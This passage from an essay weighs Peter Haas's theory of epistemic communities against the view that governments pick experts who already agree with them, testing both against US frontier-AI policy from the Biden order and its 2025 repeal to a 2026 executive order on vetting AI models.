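The political scientist Peter Haas offered the best-known theory of how experts change policy. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, he described an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines and countries, but they share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and policies they want adopted.

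In Haas's account, experts gain influence when leaders face an unfamiliar problem and can't tell which policy would serve their interests. Leaders turn to people who seem to understand the problem, and these experts define it and suggest answers. Some of them take government posts, where they can put their ideas into rules and budgets. When members of the same expert community advise several governments, those governments start to adopt similar policies. Haas studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean and argued that countries took stronger action after ecologists gained a foothold in their administrations.

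Much of this fits frontier AI. The announcement of Mythos Preview left ministers uncertain, and many of the people they consulted share training, funders and beliefs about the dangers. They also move between think tanks and government. Matheny went from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to the Biden White House and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan became a leading architect of limits on chip exports to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

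The rival view is that governments pick experts who already agree with them. An administration that wanted to restrict China's access to chips would hire people who had argued for doing so, and use their expertise to write and defend the policy. The political scientist Christina Boswell, who studied immigration policy, argued in 2009 that officials often use expert knowledge to make themselves look competent or to support positions they already hold. On this view, the main decision would have been much the same if the advisers had all stayed at Georgetown.

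Buchanan says he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Georgetown kept paying him, but the federal government reimbursed the university, so CSET's donors did not directly pay his White House salary. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already share their opinions. Someone can therefore move from a funded research centre to the White House without the donor, the centre or the adviser having changed anyone's mind.

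To tell the two theories apart, an investigator needs to know what officials believed before they met the experts. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His wording suggests that the testimony reinforced a fear he already had. A senator who had opposed any new AI rules and then changed his vote would be better evidence for Haas's theory. The theory would also gain support if governments with opposing politics adopted the same measure after hearing the same experts, provided the experts hadn't merely told each government what it wanted to hear.

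Both theories may be right about different parts of a decision. When an event makes a problem urgent, a government may need technical help from people it would not otherwise have consulted, but its politics will affect which of their proposals it adopts. The experts who warned about AI in 2023, for example, had little control over which party would win the next election.

### Advice that governments ignored or reversed

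Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to Cruz's letter, RAND researchers had warned in a paper published in April 2024 that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and recommended that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Congress passed no such law, so the requirement to report safety tests ended with the order, even though the companies' models were becoming more capable.

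The repeal supports the view that governments choose their experts. Much of the research behind the order had not changed since before the election, but the new president had campaigned against the policy. The repeal is weaker evidence about RAND's earlier influence, because a later government can reverse a decision that advice did change.

Sixteen months later the same administration was considering its own vetting system. *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, in Tom's Hardware, described this as a reversal of its earlier approach. This is closer to what Haas would predict, since a surprising new model had made officials less certain about their policy. But the experts who wanted compulsory licensing did not get it, and both the May draft and the final order expressly rule out a mandatory licence or government clearance, according to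 *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* in Tech Policy Press. The administration's own testers at the Commerce Department also had little effect on its decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's models.

Some effects of advice can outlast a repeal. The Commerce Department set up the American testing centre soon after the 2023 order, to help carry it out. The centre survived under new names, kept working with developers, and can now supply evaluations for Trump's voluntary reviews. If RAND's advice helped produce the 2023 order, it may also have indirectly helped provide the staff and agreements that a hostile administration found useful in 2026.
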